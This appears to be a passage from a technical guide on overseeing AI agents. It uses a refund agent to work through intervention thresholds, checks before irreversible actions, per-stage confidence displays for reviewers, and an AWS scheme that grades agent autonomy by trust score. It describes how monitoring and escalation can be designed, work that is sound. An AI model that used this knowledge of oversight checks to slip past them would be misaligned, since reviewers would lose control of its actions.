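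Let f be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by f × r − (1 − f) × d, so intervention helps only if

f > d / (r + d)

In a 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did. In the full test of 202 tasks, the warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d was rough because few pilot runs succeeded without help.

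A careful human reviewer should do much better. If reviewers correct 80% of bad refunds and spoil 2% of good ones, review improves the success rate whenever more than 2.4% of refunds would fail without it. To estimate both rates, the shop could send a random sample of refunds to review at each level of the trust estimate and compare the results with similar refunds the agent completed alone.

The same comparison works with more than two options. Sharma and Shah propose an architecture that lets the system proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, escalate to a person or stop. The shop should choose the option with the highest expected value.

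### Checking before each irreversible stage

A single check at the end of the run is often too late. Sharma and Shah warn that by the time a filter examines an agent's output, the agent may already have changed something outside the system. The example refund agent's only irreversible stage is payment, so one check just before it is enough. An agent that also deletes a duplicate order and emails the customer needs a check before each of those actions too.

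The best time to check is usually just before an irreversible action. Until then, waiting risks little more than wasted work, and the agent may find more evidence or correct its own mistake. Lin and colleagues describe this as a stopping problem, because each further step may bring useful evidence but may also remove the chance to recover.

Each extra check also stops some good runs, so the shop should not add checks to stages that are easy to reverse. Each check can have its own threshold. If sending a correct email gains 1 and sending a wrong one loses 1, the threshold for sending it is 0.5, while the threshold for the payment is still 0.8.

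Early checks should test the agent's next action, because early forecasts of whether the whole run will succeed can be poor. For instance, before the agent sends the email, the shop can check whether the amount in it matches the order. The chain rule still applies to the whole run, so three actions that each just pass at 0.80 have only a 0.51 chance of all being right.

### Showing the stage confidences beside the total

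Two refunds with the same trust estimate may need different amounts of review. Suppose one has the usual local confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and another has 0.842 at every stage. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.503 for both. If a reviewer checks the 0.60 stage of the first refund and confirms that the payment will reach the right account, the estimate rises to 0.838 and the agent can proceed. Confirming any one stage of the second refund raises its estimate only to 0.597.

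The right response to a doubt also depends on its cause. Lin and colleagues recommend asking the user when a request is ambiguous and looking up information when the model lacks a fact. A reviewer can't tell from a total of 0.503 which response would help, so the reviewer should see each stage's confidence, the outcome it refers to and the evidence for it.

There is little evidence that this display improves reviewers' decisions. King and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two worked cases, including the low score that a reviewer could trace and overrule, but they didn't test it with reviewers. Stage confidences might even mislead reviewers into checking only the lowest one, in which case they would miss the error if the agent had misunderstood the request with 0.98 confidence.

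### A documented system with levels of autonomy

The Amazon Web Services guide *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system in which a score from 0 to 100 sets an agent's permissions. The score covers the agent's last 50 actions and is a weighted mean of accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each), and efficiency (15%).

| Level | Score | What the agent may do |
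|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Use full access, with review only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. To move up, it must keep its score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next level for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum. Without that minimum, an agent with zero for safety and 100 for everything else would score 80 and count as trusted. If reviewers reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

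AWS presents this as a design for developers to adapt and reports no results from its use. The levels aren't calculated from gains and losses, and a score of 91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of success. Fifty actions are too few to establish high reliability, since an agent that makes a mistake in 2% of its actions has a 36% chance of making none in 50. If each refund takes four actions, the window covers about 12 refunds.

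The score is based on the agent's recent record, so an autonomous agent would keep the same level for an easy refund and a doubtful one. AWS adds checks before every tool call, including one that compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy. A shop could similarly use the level to cap how much the agent may refund, and use the trust estimate to decide whether the agent may make a particular refund alone. The cap would still limit the loss if the estimate were wrong.
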